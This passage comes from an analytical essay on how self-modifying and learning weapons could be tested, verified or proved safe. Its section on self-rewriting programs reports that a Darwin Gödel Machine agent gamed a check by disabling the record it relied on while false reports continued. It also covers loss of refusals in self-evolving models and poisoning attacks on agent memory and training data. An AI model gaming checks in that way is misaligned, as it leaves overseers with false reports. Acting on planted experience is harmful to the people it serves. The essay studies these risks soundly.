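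*Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, a paper from August 2026, measured a similar loss in language models. It followed models from three families through 500 steps of training in which the models improved themselves. The share of requests they refused, a common measure of safety training, fell by about 25 percentage points and settled at 70–75%. Nobody had asked the models to become less cautious, but the training rewarded capability and did nothing to preserve refusals.

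The pattern held for both training methods tested, so it is probably not a quirk of one method. The paper calls the loss an inherent risk of unconstrained self-evolution and predicts that longer training will worsen it, but that prediction fits poorly with refusal rates that had levelled off. The tests also involved text models declining requests, whereas a munition's rule against firing near a hospital might be in separate code that retraining doesn't change. The finding matters most for designs in which the model has learned the restraint.

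Field data also depend on the weapon's own actions. A loitering munition that mistakes a milk tanker for a missile launcher and attacks it may destroy the only evidence of the error. If the log records a successful strike on a launcher, retraining on it will teach the next model to classify milk tankers as launchers. Objects that the munition ignored also seldom enter the data with a correct label, so later versions continue to miss the same kinds of target. Human analysts can correct some of these errors with other imagery, which is a reason to have people review the recordings before retraining.

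An enemy can also plant data. It might drive real launchers around under civilian tarpaulins until the model associates tarpaulins with launchers. A retrained weapon could then mistake civilian vehicles under tarpaulins for launchers even after the enemy has gone, whereas such a trick works on a frozen weapon only while the deception lasts.

### Programs that rewrite their own code

No published system of this kind is a weapon. The evidence comes from software agents, mostly coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to write and edit code. The best-known example is the Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was beneficial, but it relies on a test instead of a proof.

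The system begins with an archive containing one simple agent. In each round, it picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. It gives the parent's logs from earlier tests to a language model, which proposes a new feature. The parent then writes that feature into a copy of its own code, and the new agent attempts a set of programming tasks. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent. Zhang and colleagues keep the weaker agents because some of them lead to better ones later. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents.

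The agents' language model stayed frozen while the code around it changed. One agent gained a tool for replacing a few lines instead of a whole file, and others began making several attempts at a task and choosing between them. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test made from real software faults, compared with 20% for the original.

On a second benchmark, Polyglot, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used during the search. On the full benchmark it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, a gain nearly a third smaller, as expected when a search picks the highest of many scores. The rest of the improvement seems real, because the agent that evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which was not used in its evolution, and the improvements carried over to other language models.

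Zhang and colleagues then scored new agents on a different goal. The language model sometimes reported using a tool it had not used, and the agents had to prevent this. One agent made genuine progress and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two modifications, but it had disabled the record the check relied on, against instructions, and the false reports continued. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking code from the agents, and found that this kind of gaming was more common when the code was not hidden.

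The experiment's safeguards would be hard to reproduce in a weapon on a mission. Every agent ran in an isolated environment with a time limit, the archive preserved each change for review, and the agents could not alter the process that selected them. A run took about two weeks, whereas a drone that met an unfamiliar jammer would have minutes at most to adapt and could not test 80 versions of itself against the enemy first.

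Newer agents do change during a task. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes Live-SWE-Agent, which revises its own tools while it works on a software problem. Others keep their code fixed but store notes, instructions and reusable skills that affect their later behaviour. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) studies agents whose language model stays fixed and whose behaviour changes only through this kind of stored memory. Its tests include simulated household robots that gather experience from harmless tasks and then receive harmful instructions. Checking that such an agent's model parameters match the approved version would not detect changes to its memory.

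Attackers can also exploit an agent's stored experience. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, tried 40 attacks on Hermes, an open-source agent that evolves by design. All 40 had effects that persisted in the agent, and its security scanner blocked only 2.5% of attacks through stored experience. In an agent that does not change itself, a restart usually removes the effect of such an attack. Lin and colleagues also argue that a self-evolving agent has no unchangeable part that a defence could rely on. That is true of some designs, but the Darwin Gödel Machine kept its selection process where its agents could not change it, and a weapon's designers could protect its firing limits in the same way.

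Several recent papers report that agents become less safe as they change. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey that covers robots, lists four ways this happens: shifts in the model's parameters, accumulated memories, corrupted tools and degraded procedures. *SEABench* (2026) fairly objects to part of this evidence. A higher failure rate in evolved agents does not show that an agent's changes to itself caused any particular failure, since some failures would have happened anyway by chance. The F-15 team could trace the rocking to a single weight because it had recorded all the weights in flight, but an investigator with only the wreckage of a munition could not trace a failure this way.

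### The case for adaptation

Frozen software fails too, and in war the enemy has a reason to make it fail. Suppose the detector's real targets are vehicles that score evenly between 0.90 and 1, and the enemy repaints them so that every score drops by 0.08. If the threshold is frozen at 0.90, the detector recognises only a fifth of them until someone sends an update. If the software instead uses the adjustment rule from earlier, which drifted even when nothing had changed, the threshold falls far enough after 12 batches to catch all of them.

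Bosworth cites a B-1A bomber that the US Air Force lost in 1984 after its wing sweep changed without the matching transfer of fuel. This made the aircraft less stable than its control system could handle. An adaptive control system might have coped.

The MH-96 worked well for most of its life. During re-entry it damped out oscillations earlier than the fixed controls on the other two X-15s, and pilots preferred it for flights outside the atmosphere. It also worked when engineers fitted a distorted tail surface or coated one side of the tail with experimental material. In the simulator it kept the aircraft flyable with aerodynamics that a pilot could not have managed unaided. NASA lists as an advantage that designers did not need to know the aircraft's aerodynamics accurately in advance. That would be attractive for a cheap drone that its users repair in the field and load with whatever they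 have.

These successes support adaptive steering much better than adaptive target selection. An autopilot's sensors measure within a fraction of a second whether the aircraft turned as intended, so a bad adjustment usually produces an error that the next adjustment can correct. The detector gets no similar measurement of whether it classified an object correctly. A repainted tank and an ordinary tractor might both score 0.85, and the rule would lower the threshold for either.

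## How many tests would be enough

In the field, nothing reliably shows when a detector has picked the wrong target, so testers have to find out before deployment how often this happens. They can calculate the minimum number of trials from how rare these errors must be.

### The minimum for a clean record

Suppose a weapon fails in each engagement with probability p. The testers have defined failure in advance, for example as attacking a vehicle that is not a military target. The chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers want a weapon as bad as p to have little chance of producing such a record. By convention they allow it 5%, which gives 95% confidence:

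(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For a failure rate of one in a thousand, this is 2.9957 / 0.0010005 = 2,994.2, so the testers need 2,995 clean runs. As a rule of thumb, n is about 3/p.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Time at ten runs a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 6 days |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 1 month |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 10 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 8 years |
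| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | 820 years |

These figures assume that the weapon never fails during the tests. If it fails once, the testers need about 4,740 runs instead of 2,995 to support the same claim. Even a weapon that fails on average only once in 10,000 engagements, ten times better than required, has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 2,995 runs.

### Claims too strong to test

In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli applied this kind of reasoning to aircraft in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They took a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, or one in about ten billion hours. At that rate, a single failure would take an average of 1.14 million years to appear with one copy of the system running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

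Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for software that runs quickly but rarely receives inputs. If a program gets one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing time falls to 1.3 years. However, they point out that someone must also determine whether each answer was right, which often takes longer than running the program. A munition might qualify for the exception because it decides whether to attack only a few times per flight, but checking its answers requires knowing what every object in every test scene really was.

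They also rejected the popular shortcut of running three separately written programs and following the majority, because showing that the programs fail independently would take an infeasible number of tests. If each program fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence predicts. Repeated evolutionary searches easily produce different programs, but those evolved with the same simulator and fitness function could easily fail on the same inputs, as the Core War programs grew alike in behaviour while their code stayed different.

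Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what a clean record says about the future. If an observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate, and the system has run for a time t₀ without failing, then:

chance of a further time t without failure = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The chance that a clean period will be followed by another equally long one is therefore only 50%. After 2,995 clean trials, the chance that the next 10,000 engagements will be clean is about 23%. An observer can be more confident only if they had good reasons to trust the system before testing. In one of their examples, someone who tests for a thousand hours and wants to claim a million must already more or less believe the claim.

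Finding and fixing faults does not avoid this problem. Littlewood and Strigini give test data from a command and control system whose developers fixed each fault as it appeared. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total running time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated time between failures grew less than fourfold. Frequent faults turn up early, and the rare ones that remain take much longer to find.

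Kalra and Paddock made the best-known calculation of this kind, for self-driving cars, in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Americans were dying in crashes at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. If each mile is a trial, the formula requires 275 million miles without a death to show that a driverless car is no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Showing that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance that the test detects the difference, would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. Showing that they crash no more often than people do, counting crashes of every severity, would take only 1.6 million miles without a crash, or about a month.

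Weapons testers would probably aim for something between these extremes. Littlewood and Strigini observe that military systems often have looser safety requirements than similar civil ones, because the sophistication that makes them riskier also protects their users from the enemy. Kalra and Paddock had a human benchmark, but to make the same comparison for a weapon, testers would first need to know how often soldiers attack the wrong target.

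### What the calculation assumes

The 2,995 runs must be independent. Suppose testers fly ten nearly identical approaches on each of 300 days. If the ten approaches on any day always succeed or fail together, the testers have only about 300 independent trials, which can rule out a failure rate of one in a hundred but not one in a thousand. Testers rarely know how closely their runs are linked. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako, 2022) gives assessors a way to include this uncertainty in the calculation and see whether it changes the result.

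The runs must also be separate from those used to select the program, because developers who choose a program for its clean record are partly selecting for luck. Each condition must occur in the runs as often as it will in use. If a fifth of real engagements will happen in fog, about a fifth of the runs should too.

Finally, the software must stay the same throughout the trials.

### When the software changes

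If the calculation is applied strictly, every new version counts as a new weapon and needs its own 2,995 clean runs. If 100 vehicles learn separately, testing one version from each takes 299,500 runs. With daily updates, those vehicles could produce 3,000 versions in a month, and testing them all would take almost nine million runs.

The requirement is this strict because even a small change can do great harm. Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no limit to how much a bad fix can reduce reliability. They see no way to become confident in a fix except to run the new version for a long time without a failure. Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles likewise apply to one version of a car's software, and a self-driving company would normally update that software many times in 12.5 years.

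Testing a fleet takes fewer runs if the testers make a weaker claim, about the fleet's average failure rate. If they draw one of the hundred vehicles at random for each run, 2,995 runs without a failure show that the average is below one in a thousand. That is about 30 runs per vehicle. But if one vehicle had learned to fail in 5% of its engagements and the others never failed, the average would still be only one in 2,000, which greatly understates the risk of sending out that vehicle.

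Testers can also treat a whole mission as one trial. Suppose a weapon starts every mission from the same approved version, updates its parameters by a fixed learning rule, and discards what it has learned at the end. After 2,995 missions without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that fewer than one mission in a thousand includes a failure, however often the software updates itself during a mission. This weakens Roff's claim that nobody can adequately test a learning weapon.

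The drawback is that each trial is longer and has to include an enemy who tries to mislead the learning. The result also doesn't show when in a mission the weapon is most likely to fail. Butler and Finelli point out that estimating a failure rate that varies over time takes even more testing than estimating a constant one. If the weapon keeps what it has learned from one mission to the next, a single trial would have to cover its whole service life.

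### When old evidence carries over

IEC 61508, an international standard for the safety of electronic control systems, accepts evidence from past use only for an identical system in identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, argue that this discards useful information, because small changes rarely ruin a system. It is hard to work out how much less the old evidence should count after a change. The UK's defence research laboratory partly funded their work through a project on underwater vehicles that learn.

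The old version's test record applies in full to the new version if engineers can prove that both give the same outputs at the same times for every possible input. Much of the record still applies if they can prove that the change affects only some situations. Suppose the old version's failure rate is below one in a thousand, and an update can alter behaviour only in snow, which accounts for 2% of engagements. Testers then need 59 runs in snow without a failure to show that the new version fails there less than 5% of the time. Failures in snow add at most 0.02 × 0.05, or one in a thousand, to the overall rate, which stays below two in a thousand. Each bound has 95% confidence, so together they have at least 90%.

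Limits on the change can also help if testers know which permitted setting is the worst. Suppose the self-adjusting detector described earlier can only move its threshold between 0.80 and 0.90. If it accepts an object at 0.85, it would also accept that object at 0.80, so 2,995 clean runs at 0.80 rule out too many false targets at every permitted setting. The detector misses the most targets at 0.90, so another 2,995 clean runs there rule out too many missed targets. This doesn't work for a neural network with a million adjustable weights, because no single setting is the worst for all inputs. Engineers could not tell from the limits on each weight in NASA's F-15 which combination would make the aircraft least stable.

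Engineers often can't prove any of this but have good reason to think that the new version is no worse. Conservative Bayesian methods quantify that belief. An ordinary Bayesian calculation requires a probability for every possible failure rate, which few people could justify. In a conservative one, the assessor makes only one or two statements they can defend, then reports the worst result that any set of probabilities consistent with those statements would give.

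In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020), the simplest case has an old version with a known failure probability, p_A, and an assessor who is confident to degree c that the new version is no worse. Before any tests of the new version:

expected failure probability ≤ 1 − (1 − p_A) × c

The bound is harsh because, in the worst case, a bad update fails every time. Testing the new version quickly rules that out. The table takes p_A as 0.1% and uses this bound, along with a related formula that the paper reviews, for the position after 100 clean runs:

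| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Worst-case expected failure probability, untested | After 100 clean runs |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.20% | 0.10% |
| 99% | 1.10% | 0.10% |
| 90% | 10.1% | 0.14% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 0.38% |

If testers are 99% confident in the update, 100 clean runs restore almost everything that the old record supported. Starting again would take 2,995. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because an expected value can hide a small chance of something much worse. But 100 runs is a realistic amount of testing for software that people retrain between missions.

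The 99% is hard to justify. Salako and colleagues would base it on how often similar past changes have made things worse. Littlewood and Strigini use a formula for the chance that a process succeeds next time, which is (n + 1) / (n + 2) if it has succeeded n times out of n and the observer began with no opinion. Reaching 99% therefore takes 98 harmless updates in a row, and someone has to establish that each was harmless. A long run of small parameter adjustments would also be weak evidence about the first time a program rewrites its navigation routine.

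Testers can underestimate a new program's failure rate even when they are certain it is no worse than the old one. Suppose the old program fails in either 10% or 0.1% of engagements, and testers consider these equally likely. The update would cut a 10% rate to 1% but leave a 0.1% rate unchanged, so the new program is certainly no worse. It then completes 100 test runs without failing. A program that fails 10% of the time would almost never do this, but one that fails 1% of the time would do it 37% of the time. Testers who reused their old beliefs for the new program would expect it to fail in 0.1% of engagements after those runs, when the correct figure is 0.36%. Littlewood and colleagues warn assessors about this mistake.

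*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) extended the method to the worst-case probability that software will keep operating without failure. But the method's standard examples are nuclear plants and road vehicles. When a power station replaces its shutdown software, the reactor and its hazards stay the same, but an enemy may change tactics as soon as a new weapon appears.

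### An enemy chooses the conditions

Salako and colleagues write a system's failure rate as a sum over the types of situation it meets:

failure rate = t₁q₁ + t₂q₂ + … + t_kq_k

Here t is how often a type of situation occurs, and q is how often the system fails in it. In war, an enemy has some control over t and wants the weapon to fail, whereas in civilian life t changes slowly and nobody is trying to make it worse.

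Suppose a targeting program fails only when a vehicle carries a reflective sheet at a certain angle, and then it fails half the time. If such a sheet appears in one test engagement in a thousand, the overall failure rate is 0.05%. The weapon meets a requirement of at most one failure in a thousand engagements, and the testers are right to report that it passes. Then the enemy discovers the weakness and puts a sheet at that angle on every vehicle. The failure rate rises to 50%, although the program has not changed. More random trials would only have measured the 0.05% more precisely.

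Wood (2023), in *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?*, argues that testing is never complete for military systems because adversaries keep looking for ways to undermine them. If the software is frozen, a weakness that the enemy finds in one captured copy exists in all the others until they are updated.

### More combinations than trials

Testers could try to get ahead of the enemy by covering every situation. A modest list for a munition that attacks vehicles might have 5 kinds of weather, 4 light levels, 6 terrains, 10 vehicle types, 5 coverings, 4 levels of jamming, 5 ranges and 4 densities of civilians nearby:

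5 × 4 × 6 × 10 × 5 × 4 × 5 × 4 = 480,000 combinations

Testing every combination of conditions once, at 20 runs a day, would take 66 years. The 2,995 runs of the standard test would cover at most 0.6% of the combinations. Adding one more yes-or-no condition, such as whether the road is wet, would double the number of combinations and the time needed to test them.

Ordinary products also face too many combinations of conditions to test, but engineers usually manage. Tate and Sparrow (2018), in *Acquisition Challenges of Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a car tyre. Engineers don't test it on every mixture of surface, temperature and water, because they can use physics to predict the results between tested points. This works if they know which conditions matter, there are few of them, performance changes smoothly between tested points, and they know in advance where it changes sharply.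 Tate and Sparrow, who worked at a research institute that advises the Pentagon, argue that autonomous systems will generally not meet all of these requirements.

Testers will not think to list every condition that matters. Wood recalls that six F-22 fighters crossing the Pacific in February 2007 lost their navigation, fuel systems and some of their communications at the same time when they reached the international date line. The aircraft got home safely and engineers soon fixed the fault. That software was ordinary code written by people, and testing it against a table of weather and terrain would not have revealed the problem.

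Tate and Sparrow also explain why weapons face a harder kind of requirement. A few shots can show that a marksman is able to hit a small target at 400 metres, but no number of shots can show that he will never hit a civilian. Armies don't ask for such proof from infantrymen, whom they screen and train instead, but they may well ask for it from a machine. Tate and Sparrow propose using tools that direct testing towards likely failures instead of aiming for even coverage.

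### Using evolution to find failures

Search-based testing evolves test scenarios instead of software. A scenario scores highly if the system under test behaves badly in it, so selection and mutation produce scenarios in which the system behaves worse and worse.

*Unsupervised testing of autonomy software*, which Hickey and Vlahopoulos presented at the MODSIM conference in 2026, gives an example with a military purpose. They tested software that drives an unmanned ground vehicle as it follows a leader in a simulated convoy. Their tool alters the vehicle's GPS data before it reaches the driving software. An attack could block the signal, shift the reported position by a fixed amount, or make it drift. A genetic algorithm set when each attack started, how long it lasted and how strong it was. The algorithm scored each run by how much more the vehicle strayed, sped or jerked than in a run without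 interference, and it also rewarded variety.

By the last generation, an offset of 1.1 metres with a drift of 0.1 metres per second was enough to make the vehicle fail. A person watching the convoy's position on a map would hardly notice an error that small at first. The search found many more failure conditions than random interference did, and engineers can replay each one. The attacks were simulated, but they resemble what an enemy with a GPS spoofer might attempt, so this work applies to weapons better than most civil research.

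Testers can use a similar search to look for damage done by an update. Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach*, compared a self-driving program with a retrained version of it in a simulator. Correct driving is hard to define in general, so they used rules about how the car's behaviour should change when the scene changes, such as slowing down if a pedestrian appears ahead. Their system, CoCoMagic, evolves road scenes and changes to those scenes in two separate populations, and looks for pairs of a scene and a change where one version breaks a rule much more badly than the other.

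In one scene, CoCoMagic added rain and a pedestrian on a crossing. The original program slowed and stopped. The retrained one kept its speed and passed close to the pedestrian. Yousefizadeh and colleagues repeated the search ten times with each of three methods, allowing 500 simulations per search:

| Method | Average severity of the differences found | Average running time |
|---|---|---|
| CoCoMagic | 1.55 | 7.4 hours |
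| Ordinary genetic algorithm | 1.01 | 9.0 hours |
| Random search | 1.11 | 8.9 hours |

The ordinary genetic algorithm found milder differences on average than random search did, so evolution alone doesn't guarantee a better test. When CoCoMagic started from recorded driving, with a penalty for straying from it, the scenes were 47% closer to the recordings, but it found 34% fewer distinct problems, and they were 35% less severe. A weapons tester might prefer the less realistic search, since an enemy can create unusual situations. Each comparison takes about seven hours, so the method could check a model that technicians retrain between patrols, but not one that changes every few minutes in flight.

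A search of this kind does not produce a failure rate. If it finds 50 failures in 500 scenarios, that does not mean the weapon fails 10% of the time in use, because the search favors scenarios likely to cause failures. If it finds none, the formula for clean runs does not apply either, because the scenarios were not sampled as they occur in use. An enemy with similar tools and effort would probably also struggle to find a failure, but one with a captured weapon, more computing power or a better idea might succeed.

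The search can also exploit errors in the simulator, just as a search for good programs does, and find failures that could never happen in reality. Testers should confirm the important ones on real equipment. Developers must want to find failures, and Wood warns that punishing teams for every fault leads them to hide faults rather than make fewer.

### What simulation adds

Nearly all of these methods depend on simulation. If a simulated engagement takes two minutes, a hundred computers can complete 2,995 of them in an hour and 29,956 in ten. Simulations can also include things that no test range can safely provide, such as crowds of civilians or a large enemy force. When the US Air Force was considering how to test drones controlled by programs like ALPHA, the head of its research laboratory said, "You can't get the environment you need to test it in the real world." According to Defense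 One's *The Air Force Doesn’t Know How to Test Its Future Robotic Wingmen*, he planned to rely heavily on modelling but did not know how the drones' operators would react to that.

Their doubts would be reasonable, because a clean simulated record supports a claim about the real weapon only if real engagements turn out the same way. Suppose m is the probability that the weapon succeeds in simulation but fails in the matching real engagement. Then:

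real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + m

Testers can estimate m by flying real engagements and replaying each in the simulator. If 59 simulated successes in a row match real ones, m is below 5% with 95% confidence. To show with the same confidence that m is below one in a thousand, they need 2,995 matching pairs, which requires as many real flights as the simulator was meant to replace.

Testers can do better by comparing measurements instead of outcomes. A simulator that predicts a miss distance of 2.0 metres when the real one is 2.1 has passed a stricter test than one that only predicts a hit. Testers can also check the simulator's parts separately, for example by comparing the simulated camera with recorded images, or the simulated fins with wind tunnel measurements. These checks are much more efficient, but they rely on an engineering judgement that the simulator stays accurate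 between the measured points. For an evolved program, the checks need to include the unusual manoeuvres that the program makes.

Testers can also make the simulation deliberately harder than the real world, so that its results overstate the failure rate. According to Salako and colleagues, this works when each type of situation looks the same in testing as in use, and the types in which the system fails more often come up more often in testing than in use. Suppose a weapon fails in 1% of engagements in dust and 0.01% in clear air. If a tenth of real engagements happen in dust, the real failure rate is about 0.11%. If half of simulated engagements do, the simulated rate is about 0.5%.

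Salako and colleagues also list reasons to doubt such an argument. The program that generates the tests may have defects, or the testers may be wrong about which situations are hard. An enemy may also create a type of situation that is missing from the simulator, and the weapon's failure rate there is unknown, however harsh the other tests were.

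## What can be proved about a program that rewrites itself

Trials cover only some of the situations that a weapon might meet, and an enemy can look for the others. A mathematical proof can cover every possible input. Engineers write the specification, such as a rule against firing outside a box of coordinates, in a formal language and then show step by step that the code satisfies it. A proof checker, a fairly small program that accepts only valid steps, confirms the argument. Such proofs are harder for code that changes. Some famous theorems about computation seem to rule them out, but the theorems establish something weaker.

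### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some programs finish and others run forever. The halting problem is to find one method that always correctly determines which will happen, for any program and any input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such method exists. Suppose a programmer had written one, called H. They could use it inside a second program, C, which reads the text of any program and uses H to predict whether that program halts when it receives its own text as input. C then loops forever if H predicts halting, and stops if H predicts looping. When C receives its own text, H's prediction must be wrong.

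Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to every question about what a program computes, unless the answer is the same for all programs. For a weapon, a similar argument needs only two lines:

```
run computation B
fire at the hospital
```

A two-line program that runs another program, B, and then fires at a hospital will fire only if B finishes. A method that could decide, for every program, whether it ever fires at a hospital would solve the halting problem, so no such method exists. The argument doesn't depend on self-modification and applies equally to software that never changes. A fixed program can also simulate a self-modifying one by treating the changing code as data, so self-modification adds no new kind of undecidability.

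### The argument against lethal autonomous weapons

*Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) uses these limits to argue against the promise that programmers could build the laws of war into a weapon. In its main thought experiment, an engineer with a criminal past delivers the software and source code for a railway switch. A robot must release her if the software can never send a train onto a track where people are working, and detain her otherwise. A right answer exists and the robot has all the information, but no program can find that answer in every case.

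Englert and colleagues prove that requiring switch software to respond promptly does not make it decidable whether the software can ever execute a forbidden instruction, even though the requirement rules out endless computation. Their program takes an input of n bits and runs an arbitrary computation B for at most n steps. If B finishes in that time, the program executes the forbidden instruction before stopping. Every run is short in proportion to its input, but some input triggers the forbidden instruction if and only if B would eventually finish.

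In the military version of their scenario, Englert and colleagues imagine that terrorists have tampered with the software of self-driving vehicles. Drones are supposed to land on suspicious vehicles, inspect the autopilot's program and use deadly force if and only if the program is malicious. By the theorem, any such drone must sometimes misjudge a program or fail to reach a decision. Englert and colleagues favour a ban on autonomous weapons, and they worry that a government could cite the theorem to excuse a war crime as provably unavoidable.

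### What the theorems leave open

The theorems rule out a single method that decides every program, but they still allow proofs about particular programs. Suppose a program searches the positive whole numbers for a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, such that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ, and fires if it finds them. For more than 350 years nobody could have said whether it would ever fire. Andrew Wiles's 1994 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows that it never will, provided its arithmetic does not overflow as the arithmetic in Feldt's simulator did.

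A weapon's developers can refuse any program they cannot prove safe, so they would not have had to wait for Wiles's proof. They would reject some harmless programs, losing time and performance. The drone in the thought experiment cannot refuse the autopilot, which somebody else wrote, and must either attack the vehicle or spare it. If it attacks whenever it cannot prove the autopilot harmless, it kills people in harmless cars. The argument is therefore much stronger against a weapon that has to judge an opponent's software than against developers who are choosing their own.

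Englert and colleagues concede that the undecidable cases may be rare and contrived. They also recommend that regulators require every maker to supply a specification, the software and a computer-checkable proof that the software meets the specification. This recommendation would make little sense if such proofs were impossible.

Real computers also have finite memories, which the theorems do not assume. A computer with b bits of memory has 2ᵇ possible states, so if it runs for more steps than that without new input, it must have repeated a state and will loop forever. With 20 bits there are about a million states, and a checker can visit them all. With one kilobyte there are about 10²⁴⁶⁶, far too many to check one at a time. *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe* (Hibbard, 2014) proposes a consistent and complete logic for AI agents, on the ground that the universe can hold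 no more than about 10¹²⁰ bits. Finite memory removes the obstacle in theory, but proofs about larger programs have to exploit the structure of the code instead of checking every state.

### A machine that changes only after a proof

A program can also be required to prove that a change to itself is useful before making it. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a theoretical program that works this way and may rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for proofs. It starts with an ordinary method of solving problems and a set of axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code, what its designers know about its surroundings, and its utility, which is typically the expected total reward over the rest of its lifetime.

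While the machine works, a search routine generates possible rewrites together with attempted proofs. The machine makes a rewrite only when it has proved that switching now gives more utility than leaving the code alone. The utility of leaving the code alone includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later, so the machine does not simply accept the first small gain. Schmidhuber proves that each rewrite is therefore the best available, given the axioms and the machine's resources.

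Schmidhuber's Gödel machine has to ignore any improvement it can't prove, whether because its axioms are too weak or because the proof would take too long. He remarks that humans can't do much in such cases either. In practice, though, humans run tests, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does. Wang, Piękos and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, describe a later system of this kind in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* and report a mismatch between an agent's benchmark score and its potential for further self-improvement.

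A weapon built on Schmidhuber's principle would need axioms about how the enemy behaves, and the enemy could make them false. Its proofs would also establish only that a rewrite was useful, which does not make it safe. The utility function can contain the same mistakes as a fitness function. If it rewarded destroying launchers but ignored burnt farms, there could be a valid proof that removing a restraint was useful.

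### Trusting a successor

A machine that rewrites itself repeatedly also has to check whether the next version will properly check later versions. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studied this problem with formal logic. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff preferred proofs to tests because small risks accumulate. If each rewrite has an independent 0.1% chance of corrupting the machine's goals, the chance that the goals remain intact after 1,000 rewrites is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. A proof adds no such risk if its axioms are true.

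Suppose a program that reasons by a set of rules T is about to install a successor that acts only after proving, by the same rules, that the action is safe. The program can't check each action in advance, because the successor may consider actions that the program has not. It therefore needs the general principle that whatever T proves is true. But Löb's theorem, from 1955, shows that if T can prove "if T proves this statement, then it is true", T can already prove the statement itself. If T included the principle for every statement, it could therefore prove that 0 = 1. A consistent system cannot prove in general that its own conclusions are true, or that those of a successor using the same rules are.

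The program could use stronger rules than its successor and prove that its successor's rules are sound, but each generation would then have to use weaker rules than the one before. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle, but left open how to extend them to agents that reason with probabilities, as any agent in the real world must. They acknowledged that their model was very far from a realistic AI.

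*Working through a small tiling result* (2025) reduces the problem to a program that decides whether to accept some chocolate and whether to accept another program as its successor. Every later version must also accept chocolate. For a weapon, accepting chocolate could stand for holding fire outside the permitted area. If the program accepts a successor only when it can prove that the successor and all later versions will accept chocolate, it can't accept an exact copy of itself. It can accept the copy if it instead requires a proof that the successor takes the chocolate and accepts only programs that come with a similar proof. This remedy is brittle, because the program still rejects a successor that looks for a proof that a proof exists, although such a successor ought to be acceptable.

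*Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* describes simple approaches to self-trust that cannot justify even obviously safe rewrites, and others that let an agent postpone an important task forever because it can reason at each step that a later version will do it. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that standard logics of knowledge and belief run into Löb's obstacle, and offers two logics that avoid it.

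A weapon's designers can largely avoid this problem, because it arises only when the part of the program that approves changes can itself be changed. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests restricting which parts of its code a machine may rewrite. A drone could write a new navigation routine, for example, but install it only if it passes a proof checker that the drone cannot alter. The designers would trust the checker's logic, as mathematicians trust theirs, and the drone would not have to prove its own soundness.

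### Proofs about code that changes

To prove anything about self-modifying code, engineers also need a way to describe it. Touili and Zhangeldinov give an example with five instructions:

| Instruction | First pass | Second pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Set a register to 0 | Put 2 in the register |
| 2 | Put 1 in the register | Call the operating system |
| 3 | Load four new bytes | Load four new bytes |
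| 4 | Write them over instructions 1 and 2 | Write them over instructions 1 and 2 |
| 5 | Jump to the start | Jump to the start |

The program calls the operating system on its second pass, but a reviewer reading the original file would find no such call. Ordinary verification methods would also miss it, because they treat the code in memory as fixed.

Shao, Cai and Vaynberg (2007), in *Certified self-modifying code*, dropped that assumption and treated instructions as data that the processor can execute. In their method, each statement describes what memory, including the instructions stored there, holds before and after a piece of code runs. In the example, one statement would be that if the first four bytes hold the old instructions, they hold the new ones after one pass. The next statement starts from the new instructions and establishes that the program calls the operating system. Shao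 and colleagues proved in the Coq proof assistant that the method is sound, and used it to certify a series of realistic programs.

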